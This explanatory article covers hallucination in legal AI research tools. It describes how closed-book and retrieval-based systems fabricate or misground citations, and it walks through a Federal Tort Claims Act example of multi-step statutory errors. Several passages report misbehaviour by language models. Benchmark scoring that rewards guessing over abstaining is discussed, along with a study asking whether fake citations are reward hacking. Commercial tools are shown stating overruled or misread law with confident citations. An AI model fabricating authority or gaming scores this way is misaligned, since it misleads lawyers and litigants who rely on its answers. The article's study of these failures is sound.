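# Hallucination in legal language models and errors in multi-step statutory reasoning

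## What a legal hallucination is and how a legal research tool produces an answer

Lawyers, judges and people who represent themselves in court use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to research the law and draft documents. Their answers are fluent and usually cite authority, meaning a statute, regulation or court decision offered in support of a claim. Some answers misstate the law, and others cite authority that does not exist or does not support the claim.

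These errors are commonly called hallucinations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a study of commercial legal research tools, defines a hallucination as a response that makes a false statement or falsely asserts that a source supports a statement. The definition covers fabricated authorities, which are cited cases, provisions or quotations that do not exist, like those lawyers filed in the New York case *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023. It also covers misgrounded answers, which state the law correctly but cite a real source that does not support the statement or does not apply.

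Statutory questions are also difficult because the answer often depends on combining a rule with a definition and an exception found elsewhere in the act. A model can have all the right text and still reach the wrong result. Anyone evaluating a legal tool therefore has to ask whether its errors come from missing text or bad reasoning, and it helps to know how the tool produces an answer.

### Answering from memory

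*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model as a probability distribution over tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a question, the model computes the probability of each possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. In a closed-book answer, the model relies on its training alone and looks nothing up, so it generates a citation's volume and page numbers the same way it generates the surrounding prose.

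The citation of *Brown v. Board of Education*, "347 U.S. 483", appears in many documents, so a model is likely to learn its exact numbers in training. An obscure district court ruling may appear only once or not at all. The model learns the general form of a citation (party names, volume, reporter, page, year) from all the citations in its training data, so it can produce a complete citation for either case even if it has not learned the correct details.

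Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a statistical account of why this happens. The first stage of training, pretraining, fits the model to a very large body of text. They compare generating text with the simpler task of sorting texts into valid and erroneous ones. Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible but erroneous ones. Show the model a mixture, half of it training text and half random errors, and treat the model as accepting a text whenever it assigns that text a probability above 1/|E|. The rate at which the model generates errors then has a floor:

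error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The fraction |V|/|E| is small wherever wrong answers far outnumber right ones. δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from those of the training text at that threshold, and pretraining pushes it towards zero. So if a model cannot tell true statements from false ones about some class of facts, it will generate false statements about those facts, even when the training text contained no errors.

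True statements are hardest to tell from false ones when the facts follow no pattern. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives the example of birthdays: if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Case citations are similar, since nothing about a dispute determines the page on which a reporter printed the decision.

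Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the way models are scored discourages this. Developers choose between versions of a model by their benchmark results, and nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If the best guess has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing scores higher on average however small p is. They propose telling the model in the question that a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence the examiner requires. A guess then earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points on average, which is positive only if p is greater than t. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points, and a citation with an even chance of being right loses one point on average.

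*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the work, adds an example from SimpleQA, a factual quiz. OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it answers almost every question and has an error rate above three quarters. GPT-5-mini often declines to answer and makes far fewer errors.

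Dahl and colleagues cited theoretical work which held that hallucination is inevitable. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the 2025 paper, rejects this because a model can abstain when uncertain. The two positions are closer than they look, because the floor above applies to pretrained models whose probabilities match their training text. It would not apply to a system that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and returned "I don't know" to all others.

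One experiment has tested the incentive account on legal material, with mixed results. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, asked twelve openly available model versions 900 questions on US federal case law, science and medicine. Some of the models were only pretrained and others had further training. Requesting at least two citations raised the estimated share of answers with a fabricated or misgrounded citation from 34% to 74% in the further-trained models. In the pretrained-only models, the share fell from 9% to under 1%, though those models seldom cite anything. Requesting a longer answer without mentioning sources had a smaller effect, so length does not explain the rise.

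Naboulsi's conclusion about the cause is "possibly, but not proven". The experiment did not vary the reward during training, and simply following the instruction could produce the same figures. A further prediction, that fabrication would rise most for real but obscure works, was wrong. The study also did not test any frontier models. The prompt effect is the useful finding for lawyers, because legal research questions ordinarily ask for supporting authority.

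### What closed-book tests have found

Dahl and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of legal hallucination. They drew random cases from the federal district courts, the courts of appeals and the Supreme Court, and wrote fourteen types of question about them. The easy ones asked whether a case exists, which court decided it or who wrote the majority opinion. Harder ones asked for a quotation, the year in which a later court overruled the case, or whether two cases agree. The study tested ChatGPT 4, ChatGPT 3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. ChatGPT 4 hallucinated on 58% of the questions and Llama 2 on 88%, though Magesh and colleagues quote the range as 58% to 82%. The models did better on newer and more prominent cases, as the statistical account predicts, and they often accepted a false premise in the question.

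Those figures are outdated because newer models have long since replaced all four that were tested. The questions were also about cases picked at random, which made them harder to answer from memory than most questions a lawyer asks.

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight successive ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 case citations against the databases CourtListener and Westlaw. About 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models were hallucinated. The rate fell to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. These figures count only cases that do not exist and case names that do not match the reference. They exclude real cases cited for something the court never held, so each figure is a minimum.

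*LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) gave 21 models research questions built from 1,000 US opinions and asked for the citations the court had relied on. The best score was 6.80 out of 100. Real cases that the court did not cite also count as misses, so the score is a poor measure of fabrication. A more informative result is that, for 20 of the 21 models, more than 94% of the low-scoring answers on the recovery tasks gave a specific case or citation instead of abstaining. Telling the models to express uncertainty reduced these confident failures somewhat but did not make the citations more accurate.

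The strongest recent models seldom invent statutory provisions. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai law, found that the best of its 33 models almost never cite a nonexistent section from memory. Weaker models still do, and most of what they invent is whole laws. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that, of 5,140 numbered provisions cited by fifteen models, 1.6% did not exist and 45.2% were real but did not support the statement they were cited for. Checking only whether each provision exists would have missed nearly all of these errors. The share of correct citations ranged from 90.3% for GPT-5.4 to 23.1% for the weakest model.

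### From the question to the cited answer

Most legal research tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step fetches documents and the model answers from them rather than from memory. Magesh and colleagues compare this to an open-book exam. If a user asks when a court decided *Brown*, a RAG tool looks up the case and gives the record to the model, which would otherwise produce a year from its training.

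Statutes and judgments are long, so software splits them into chunks, often a few paragraphs each, before anyone asks a question. Suppose section 12 of an act requires notice within 30 days and section 3 says that "days" excludes weekends. If the two sections are in separate chunks, a search can return the deadline without the definition. A split in the middle of a section can also separate a rule from its exception, and neither chunk shows that anything is missing.

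Next, a second model embeds each chunk, converting it into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It later does the same to the question. But "legal correctness is not a matter of semantic similarity," as *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) puts it. A repealed provision and its replacement may differ by a few words, and neighboring states may use nearly identical language for rules with different effects, so their embeddings will be close together.

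When a user asks a question, the search step ranks the chunks by comparing embeddings, matching keywords or both, and returns the top few. If it returns too few, it can leave out a provision the answer needs. Returning more brings in passages that resemble the question but are irrelevant to it, and Magesh and colleagues point to evidence that these passages make answers worse. When a question is new or unsettled, no document in the database contains the answer, but the search will usually return passages anyway.

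The software then combines the question, the retrieved chunks and a set of instructions into one prompt for the model. Many tools filter or shorten the chunks first, which can remove the sentence that mattered or the heading that identified the court and the date.

The model still generates its answer one token at a time, as it does in a closed-book answer, but the retrieved passages now influence the probabilities without fully controlling them. Magesh and colleagues warn that a model which saw far more training text about a general rule than about its exception may follow the general rule even when the prompt contains the exception. As Kalai and colleagues noted in 2025, scoring that gives no credit for abstaining also still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful.

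Last, the tool attaches citations. In some designs the model writes source markers as it generates the answer, and in others a separate program matches finished sentences to passages. With either method, a citation can link to a real document that does not support the sentence.

Errors can build on one another. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, a research tool from LexisNexis, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case, perhaps because the name matched. A different judge had written that opinion, which was unpublished and rarely cited, and the tool's summary named a third judge. The search had returned an irrelevant case, and the model based its answer on it without correcting the false premise that Wilgarten existed.

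The search step and the model also interact in ways that are hard to predict, so a good result for one component is weak evidence about a tool that pairs it with another. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested combinations of two search methods and four models on the EU's data protection regulation (the GDPR) and a national civil code. With GPT-5 on the GDPR, replacing keyword search with embeddings raised the share of answers containing a hallucinated claim from 20.1% to 36.2%. With the open model Mixtral on the civil code, the same change lowered it from 41.1% to 13.7%.

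Some systems let the model decide whether to search. In *NitiBench+*, how many citations models invented when they had a search tool depended largely on whether they used it, and those that rarely or never did kept citing nonexistent sections. Searching helps but does not eliminate hallucinations. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models in long conversations about legal cases, medical guidelines, research questions and coding. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, still hallucinated about 30% of the time.

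### Correctness and groundedness

Magesh and colleagues judge an answer on correctness and groundedness. An answer is correct if it is factually accurate and relevant to the question. It is grounded if it cites valid, applicable authority for its key propositions, misgrounded if it cites authority that does not support them or does not apply, and ungrounded if it cites nothing.

The table applies both properties to one question, whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. It does, under *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015). Magesh and colleagues assess groundedness only for correct answers. The last three rows extend their scheme to incorrect answers.

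| Answer | Source cited | Correct? | Relation to the source | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | *Obergefell v. Hodges* | Yes | Grounded | Accurate |
| Yes | *Miranda v. Arizona*, on police questioning | Yes | Misgrounded | Hallucination |
| Yes | None | Yes | Ungrounded | Incomplete |
| No | A 2014 appeals decision that *Obergefell* reversed | No | The source agrees but is no longer good law | Hallucination |
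| No | *Obergefell v. Hodges* | No | The source holds the opposite | Hallucination |
| No | None | No | No source | Hallucination |

A refusal counts as incomplete, like a correct answer without a source, because neither makes a false assertion.

Lawyers and computer scientists disagree about the fourth row. In computer science, groundedness usually means agreement with the documents the search step supplied. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a benchmark of Canadian case law, measures it as the fraction of an answer's claims that the supplied evidence supports, and distinguishes this from legal correctness. A tool that retrieves a repealed section and repeats it faithfully gets a perfect score on that measure. Magesh and colleagues call such an answer a hallucination because they assess the search and the model together and check whether the cited authority governs.

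Their example from Lexis+ AI shows how convincing the error can look. The tool answered a question on abortion law with the "undue burden" standard of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. It linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real decision that described *Casey*'s standard and that no court had overturned. A reader who followed the link would have missed the mistake unless they knew that *Casey* had been overruled. Magesh and colleagues consider errors of this sort potentially more dangerous than an invented case, which a search of any legal database can expose.

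### What vendors meant by "hallucination-free"

In 2023 and 2024 the two largest legal publishers promoted RAG as a way to eliminate, or nearly eliminate, hallucinations. A Thomson Reuters executive said in February 2024 that it "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero" in Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations". Neither company published evidence with these claims, and Magesh and colleagues later measured hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in the two companies' tools.

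Part of the gap comes from differing definitions of "hallucination". One Thomson Reuters executive appeared to use the word only for an invented case, statute or regulation, while a company press release defined it as answers that "sound plausible but are completely false". The LexisNexis claim holds if it means that each link opens a real document. Magesh and colleagues observe that, by that standard, a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would be free of hallucinations. The narrow definition also excludes the most typical errors of RAG tools. According to *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, these tools tend to cite real documents that are out of date or incomplete. Users still trust such output. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted copying propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without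 confirming them.

Researchers' hallucination rates also depend on how they define hallucination. Das and colleagues tested GPT-5 on the GDPR and found rates of 20.1% with keyword search and 36.2% with embeddings when they counted every claim that the evidence failed to support. When they counted only claims that the evidence contradicted, the rates fell to 10.7% and 5.3%, so embeddings now had the lower rate.

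## Where a model can slip when it works through a statute

Applying a statute to facts takes several steps, and a model can make a mistake at any of them. It has to find the rule, work out what the defined terms mean, follow references to other provisions, and apply the exceptions and any exceptions to those exceptions. It also has to use the version in force when the events occurred and sometimes calculate an amount. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026), a study of AI tools that compare statutes across jurisdictions, found that all the systems it evaluated confused related legal concepts and misread statutory exceptions.

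### A worked example: the Federal Tort Claims Act

The United States is immune from lawsuits unless Congress consents to them. In the Federal Tort Claims Act, Congress consented to suits over many torts, which are civil wrongs such as negligence and battery. Whether the Act covers a battery by a federal officer depends on a rule, an exception, an exception to the exception and a definition.

The facts in the table come from the Supreme Court's decision in *Millbrook v. United States* (2013). Kim Millbrook, a federal prisoner, alleged that correctional officers sexually assaulted him on March 5, 2010, and sued the United States for battery, among other torts. The quotations come from govinfo's text of the official US Code, § 1346 and *§ 2680. Exceptions*.

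| Step | Provision | Result for the battery claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the rule | § 1346(b)(1) covers injury from the "negligent or wrongful act or omission" of a federal employee | The United States can be liable |
| 2. Apply the exception | § 2680(h) excludes any "claim arising out of assault, battery" and nine other listed torts | It cannot be liable |
| 3. Apply the exception to the exception | A proviso in § 2680(h) restores liability for six of those torts, including battery, for acts of "investigative or law enforcement officers" | It can be liable if the guards are such officers |
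| 4. Resolve the defined term (**the step the tool got wrong**) | § 2680(h) defines them as federal officers "empowered by law to execute searches, to seize evidence, or to make arrests" | The government conceded that the guards qualify |
| 5. Follow the cross-reference | The proviso refers back to § 1346(b), which requires the employee to be "acting within the scope of his office or employment" | The government conceded this too |
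| 6. Check the other exceptions | § 2680(a), for example, excludes claims based on a "discretionary function or duty" | The Supreme Court did not consider any |
| 7. Use the version in force | The proviso covers claims arising on or after March 16, 1974 | It applies to events in 2010 |
| 8. Compute the amount | § 2674 excludes punitive damages and interest before judgment | Only compensation is payable |

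The United States can therefore be liable if Millbrook proves the battery and no other exception applies. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for him on the proviso and sent the case back to the court of appeals.

Magesh and colleagues asked about this waiver of immunity using Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters tool that answers from articles by the company's lawyers. The tool correctly identified § 2680(h), the proviso and the scope-of-employment condition. It then added that the officers must be "acting in their capacity to search, seize evidence, or make arrests". But the article it cited gave the opposite rule, citing *Millbrook*: "the tortious act need not occur while the officer is searching, seizing, or arresting".

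The Act mentions searches, seizures and arrests only in the definition, as powers the officer holds. The tool treated them as a requirement about what the officer was doing at the time. The Supreme Court wrote that the definition "focuses on the status of persons whose conduct may be actionable". A job title does not determine that status, according to a guide to the proviso by Democracy Forward (2026), an advocacy group.

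The added condition reverses the answer on Millbrook's facts, because the alleged assault did not take place during a search, seizure or arrest. If an officer had struck someone during an arrest, the same false rule would have produced the right answer, and a test that scored only the final answer would not have revealed the mistake.

Federal appeals courts had made this mistake too. The Third Circuit had limited the proviso to searches, seizures and arrests since 1986, and the Ninth Circuit had limited it to investigative or law enforcement activities. The Supreme Court found no support for either limit in the text. It noted that Congress had restricted a neighboring exception, § 2680(a), by activity and could have done the same in the proviso.

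This history makes the tool's error harder to explain. The model may have misread the definition, or it may have repeated an interpretation that was binding in one circuit for 27 years and probably appears in many older documents. Magesh and colleagues could see which documents the tool retrieved but not which passages reached the model, so the prompt may not have included the sentence that contradicted the answer.

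A model that handles the definition correctly can still stop before checking the other exceptions. The Supreme Court's *Martin v. United States* (2025) concerned a family's claim over a raid on the wrong house. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary of the case, the proviso overrides only the exception for intentional torts. A claim against a law enforcement officer can satisfy the proviso and still fail under another exception, such as the one for discretionary functions.

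The date matters in Millbrook's case because Congress changed a limit on prisoners' claims. In 2010, § 1346(b)(2) barred convicted felons in custody from suing over mental or emotional injury without first showing a physical injury. On March 7, 2013, less than three weeks before the Supreme Court's decision, Congress added "the commission of a sexual act" as an alternative to physical injury. Millbrook alleged physical injuries, so his claim met either version. For a prisoner with only emotional injuries from the same period, the answer could depend on which version governs, and a tool that supplied only the current text would not reveal the problem. A German test of superseded provisions checks for this kind of mistake.

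The last step here is a simple calculation. Under § 2674, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Liability of United States*, the government is generally liable to the same extent as a private individual, apart from the two exclusions in the table. If a private defendant would owe $74,000, made up of $50,000 in compensation, $20,000 in punitive damages and $4,000 in interest before judgment, the United States would owe only the $50,000. Tax statutes require much longer calculations, and some questions in the SARA tests of US tax law ask for the amount owed.

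### Evidence on the individual steps

A model can struggle to find the right rule when the facts resemble the wrong provision. *LEGO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Chinese civil law in which the question repeatedly mentions transport, which can lead a model to hold the transport company liable under the article on carriers. But the claimant has no contract with the company, and a more general article limits contractual claims to the parties to the contract. The two articles share little vocabulary, so a search for similar text may not connect them.

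The strongest models rarely misapply a defined term when the prompt includes its definition, but they have trouble when the definition is missing. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) tested models on 1,244 questions that gave a familiar word a new meaning. GPT-6-astra followed the new meaning on 99.8% of them, GPT-5.6-terra on 95.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on only 63.0%. Without the new definition, both GPT models used the ordinary meaning about 98% of the time.

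One example is a distribution agreement that defines "Trademarks" as the names listed in an exhibit. Another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorized use of the Trademarks, but doesn't show that the term has a narrow meaning. GPT-5.6-terra gave the wrong answer when asked whether the distributor had to report use of a similar name outside the exhibit, then answered correctly once it had the definition.

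In Wu and Xiao's experiments on commercial contracts, the passages retrieved by the search step included the relevant definition only 29% to 44% of the time. A search over a statute split into chunks could miss definitions in the same way. Supplying the definition fixed only about half of the errors on contract questions, but some of those errors may be faults in the test. A model drafted the answer key, and when two other models checked 20 of the contract answers, both agreed with the key on only 13.

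Cross-references also separate a rule from the words needed to understand it. *CRAwLeR* (Jalocha and Michelsen, 2026) describes a provision that reimburses police costs "in the cases referred to in paragraph 4(1)". Paragraph 4(1) concerns officers who fail to complete their training through their own fault. The first provision answers the question of whose costs are reimbursed when an officer fails training, but only paragraph 4(1) mentions training.

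Jalocha and Michelsen built Danish and Polish tests from such provisions. The best search method put the right passage among its top ten results for 55% of the Danish questions and 59% of the Polish ones. Even then, it often ranked the paragraph that explained the reference above the passage containing the answer. The researchers deliberately made the test hard by removing questions that an ordinary search could handle. When they reviewed a sample of the remaining questions, they found that about 80% worked as intended.

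Nested exceptions can defeat a model that has the full text. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, gave models an invented statute on spacecraft crews. Its flight-readiness rule has four parts:

- A: an applicant must have at least 500 flight hours and a pilot's license.
- B: applicants aged 60 or over are exempt.
- C: the age exemption does not apply to orbital missions.
- D: applicants with at least 1,000 flight hours are always exempt.

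An applicant therefore passes if the following is true:

A or (B and not C) or D

Suppose an applicant is 59, has 1,000 flight hours and has no license. A is false because the applicant has no license, and B is false because the applicant is under 60. D is true, so the applicant passes. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each gave the wrong answer in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 was right every time. Most of the models tested treated the exemption for experienced pilots as if it depended on age.

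Opus 4.6 failed seven of the 68 spacecraft scenarios. Simpson and colleagues reran each of those seven scenarios ten times, and the model got none of the 70 answers right, so taking the majority answer from repeated runs would not have helped. A prompt aimed at the problem reduced wrongful rejections from seven to four but introduced 20 wrongful approvals.

A month later, most of these failures had disappeared under the same model name, with no announced change of version. The researchers work for Aethis, which is developing a rule engine as an alternative to having a language model apply the rules. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. The experiment is good evidence that this kind of error can be systematic, but weak evidence of how often current models make it. The frontier models made no mistakes on 43 scenarios from real UK rules on English-language requirements, which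 offer alternative routes but have no three-level chain.

Average scores can hide a model's errors in handling exceptions. *From Statute to Control Flow* (2026) points out that many test questions include exceptions that the facts do not trigger, so a model can ignore them and still answer correctly. When the study gave models an outline of each statute's conditions and exceptions, the effect was clearest on questions where an exception applied.

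### How small error rates compound

The Tort Claims Act example has eight steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, the probability that it gets all eight right is p multiplied by itself eight times:

0.97⁸ ≈ 0.78

0.99⁸ ≈ 0.92

If errors at each step are independent, a model that is right 97% of the time on each step would complete an eight-step chain correctly about 78% of the time. At 99% per step, the figure is about 92%. To reach 95% for the whole chain, the model would need about 99.4% on each step.

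Treating errors at each step as independent is only an approximation, partly because mistakes tend to cluster in hard questions. Suppose a model gets every step right on nine questions out of ten, but on the tenth it gets each step right only 70% of the time. Its average accuracy is 97% per step, but it completes about 91% of eight-step chains correctly, compared with the 78% expected if errors were independent.

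There is evidence that errors cluster on particular questions, though not that they cluster across the steps within a question. On Wu and Xiao's questions with invented vocabularies, DeepSeek V4 Flash missed 78% of the questions that GPT-6-astra missed. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 29%. DeepSeek also repeated 41% of its initial errors in all ten further attempts. Agreement between two models, or between two runs of one model, is therefore weaker evidence of a correct answer than it appears.

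Chen and colleagues describe how a model can skip an exception or treat an unmet condition as satisfied, after which each new step may amplify the error. Accuracy on short, separate questions may therefore overstate accuracy late in a long chain. Multiplying the accuracy figures for each step gives the exact probability that the whole chain is right only if each figure is the probability of getting that step right when all the earlier ones were right.

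A mistake in one step does not always produce a wrong answer, either. The mistake may concern an exception that makes no difference on the facts, or the model may correct it. In a yes-or-no question, two mistakes can cancel out. The 78% figure is best read as an illustration of how quickly small error rates add up, since the true figure for a particular tool could be higher or lower.

### From a reasoning mistake to a false authority

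A reasoning mistake becomes a false statement of authority when the tool presents the result as supported by a source. This can happen in at least three ways, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

**The model misreads a provision and cites it as support for the misreading.** Researchers have observed this in commercial tools. The Tort Claims Act answer is one example, although the cause of the misreading is uncertain. Magesh and colleagues found another in an Ask Practical Law AI answer about dying declarations, which are statements by someone who believes they are about to die. Rule 804(b)(2) of the Federal Rules of Evidence admits them only in homicide prosecutions and civil cases. The answer cited the rule but stated that it could in theory apply in any case.

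**The model fills a missing step in its reasoning with an invented rule.** Researchers have observed models inventing rules and filling in missing steps separately, but the connection between the two is an inference. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research described a nonexistent paragraph in Rule 4007 of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure that supposedly made certain filing deadlines jurisdictional, meaning that they limit the court's power to hear the matter. Magesh and colleagues think the claim came from a 1996 bankruptcy court decision that the tool had retrieved. If so, the model attributed a court's statement to the rule rather than inventing a rule to complete an argument.

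Wu and Xiao provide more direct evidence of gap-filling. They had DeepSeek V4 Flash explain a term without seeing the source, then answer questions with that explanation in the prompt. Its accuracy was 71%, compared with 70% with no explanation and 97% with the source's definition. The model's own explanations corrected 86 answers but introduced 79 errors. These were multiple-choice questions about invented vocabularies, so the experiment does not show that a model would present its explanation as law.

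**A tool can reach a conclusion first and then fit a citation to it.** Magesh and colleagues repeatedly saw Westlaw's tool state a proposition from an overruled or reversed case without citing the case. Based on these answers, they suggest that the tool may write the statement first, add citations in a second pass and suppress cases that Westlaw's citation checker flags as bad law.

In one answer, the tool stated an exception to the equity clean-up doctrine without citing a source. The doctrine lets a court hearing an equitable claim also decide related legal issues. The exception's wording appeared in a Missouri case listed in the search results below the answer, but the Missouri Supreme Court had overruled that case on this point.

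In these examples the citation was missing. A second pass could also attach a real case that does not support the statement, but this is only a hypothesis. Another hypothesis is that the model reaches a conclusion before it works through the statute. Finished answers cannot show whether the second is true, because a model could write the same explanation whether or not it used that reasoning to reach the result.

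## Classifying the error in a wrong answer

An evaluator who has the answer, the sources it cites and the passages the tool retrieved can usually narrow down what went wrong. This matters because different errors need different remedies. Better search will not help a model that misreads the right provision, whereas a model that never received the provision can rely only on what it learned in training.

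### Diagnosing a single answer

Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a user who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs. The court entered judgment on May 1, 2026, and the user asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. The answer given is "yes", with a citation to Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A).

That provision is real and sets a 30-day limit for ordinary civil appeals. The next provision, Rule 4(a)(1)(B), allows 60 days when the United States or a federal agency is a party, so the deadline is June 30. A user who asked on June 10 and trusted the answer would give up an appeal they could still file.

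Four questions locate the fault:

| Question | How to check | Diagnosis if "no" | The appeal example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the cited source exist? | Look up the document, the exact provision and any quotation | Fabricated authority | Yes |
| 2. Did the search step supply the text needed? | Work out which provisions govern, then look for them in the retrieved passages | Retrieval error | Depends on whether 4(a)(1)(B) is among the passages |
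| 3. Does the cited source apply? | Compare its conditions with the jurisdiction, date, parties and stage of the case | Retrieval error if the governing text was missing, reasoning error if it was there | No, because a federal agency is a party |
| 4. Does the answer follow from the source? | Compare each claim with the text cited for it | Reasoning error, if the needed text was there | No, the provision covers ordinary appeals but not this one |

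The first check has to go below the level of the document, as the nonexistent paragraph of bankruptcy Rule 4007 showed.

The second takes the most legal work, because a list of retrieved passages does not show what is missing from it. The evaluator has to identify the governing rule, definitions and exceptions independently. In the appeal example, software that split Rule 4(a)(1) into chunks might have separated (A) from (B). *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* uses the term "mereological blindness" for this kind of failure, in which a system loses the part-whole structure of a legal text. It also helps to check whether the database contained the missing text, since no search could have found it otherwise.

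An answer can rely on an inapplicable source because either the search step or the model failed. The search step failed if the tool retrieved only 4(a)(1)(A). The model failed if the tool retrieved both provisions and the model used the wrong one. Legal RAG Bench, a benchmark covered later, makes a similar distinction by experiment.

An answer can contain several faults, so all four questions are worth answering even after one "no". The earliest fault deserves the most attention, because later ones may follow from it. Chen and colleagues note that a wrong provision can later look like a conflict between rules, and a missed prerequisite like a mistake about legal effect. Of about 430 errors in their own system, 31 concerned a provision's effect or its fit with the facts, and arose after the system had found the right provision.

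If a provision was missing from the passages given to the model, the evaluator can add it to the question and ask again. A corrected answer suggests a retrieval error, while a repeated mistake shows that the model also has trouble with the text. Several runs with and without the provision are more reliable than a single rerun, because the same question can produce different answers. When a tool hides the passages it gave the model, the evaluator often has to classify the error as "undetermined".

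### The Stanford test of commercial tools

The best-known attempt to classify errors in commercial tools is the study by Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford. They put 202 questions to three legal research products and to GPT-4. The questions fell into four groups:

- 80 general research questions, including bar exam problems, questions about legal doctrines and questions about how one Supreme Court case treated another.
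- 70 questions tied to a jurisdiction or date, such as issues on which federal appeals courts disagree, recent changes in the law and local court rules.
- 22 questions with a false premise. One requested a case in which a pedestrian could be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would have reached a solar panel.
- 30 factual questions about a case's author, year or citation.

The researchers registered the questions publicly on March 22, 2024, before running the test, so they could not pick questions after seeing which ones the tools failed. They later made small edits to fifteen questions. Leaving those fifteen out lowers the hallucination rates by one to four percentage points.

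The figures below come from tests run in spring 2024, so they are poor estimates of how often today's products fail. The team tested Lexis+ AI, Ask Practical Law AI and GPT-4 (the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo) between March 22 and April 22. It tested Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, which appeared to use GPT-4, between May 23 and 27, because Thomson Reuters had at first refused access. Lexis+ AI's responses changed even during the study, and LexisNexis has since released a second generation of the tool. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes evaluations of legal AI as snapshots of particular tools on specific tasks, and notes that they appear slowly while the field changes quickly.

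Three people graded the answers by hand, dividing the work among them. A fourth person, who had seen only the written instructions, regraded a sample of 48 and agreed on 85.4% of them. Some agreement would occur by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p* is the observed agreement and *c* is the agreement expected by chance, then:

kappa = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

Kappa is 0 when graders agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. The study's kappa was 0.77, which implies that the graders would have agreed about 37% of the time by chance. A kappa of 0.77 is substantial agreement on whether an answer was accurate, incomplete or hallucinated, but it does not cover the graders' later judgments about causes.

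| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, excluding incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 131 (65%) | 37 (18%) | 34 (17%) | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 85 (42%) | 51 (25%) | 66 (33%) | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 40 (20%) | 128 (63%) | 34 (17%) | 46% |
| GPT-4, closed-book | 98 (49%) | 17 (8%) | 87 (43%) | 47% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had the same hallucination rate but were not equally reliable. Ask Practical Law AI, which draws on a narrower set of documents, gave incomplete answers to most questions. In its remaining answers, which were either accurate or hallucinated, it hallucinated about as often as GPT-4. Readers can't see this difference from the hallucination rate unless the share of incomplete answers is also reported.

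All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of retrieval. GPT-4 had no documents to work from, and its prompt also told it to cite case law and not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. In Naboulsi's later experiment, asking for citations led to more fabricated and misgrounded ones, so the prompt may have raised GPT-4's hallucination rate.

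Results also varied by type of question. On the 30 factual questions, GPT-4 hallucinated 17 times and Westlaw's tool five times, but 23 of the Westlaw answers were incomplete. On the 70 questions tied to a jurisdiction or date, the gap was much smaller, with 34 hallucinations for GPT-4 and 29 for Westlaw's tool. The researchers deliberately chose challenging questions and do not present these rates as estimates for everyday use.

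Because answers were graded as a whole, even one immaterial false statement made an answer incorrect, so longer answers had more chances to fail. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI. Part of Westlaw's higher error rate may therefore reflect length, and the rates do not measure what share of a tool's individual claims were false.

### What caused the hallucinations

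Magesh and colleagues then assigned each hallucinated answer one or more contributing causes:

- **Naive retrieval** means that the tool failed to find the most relevant sources. Asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source defining "moral turpitude", an unrelated term.
- **Inapplicable authority** means that the tool cited or discussed a source that did not govern the question. Asked about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule, Lexis+ AI described a case about deadlines in the tax court.
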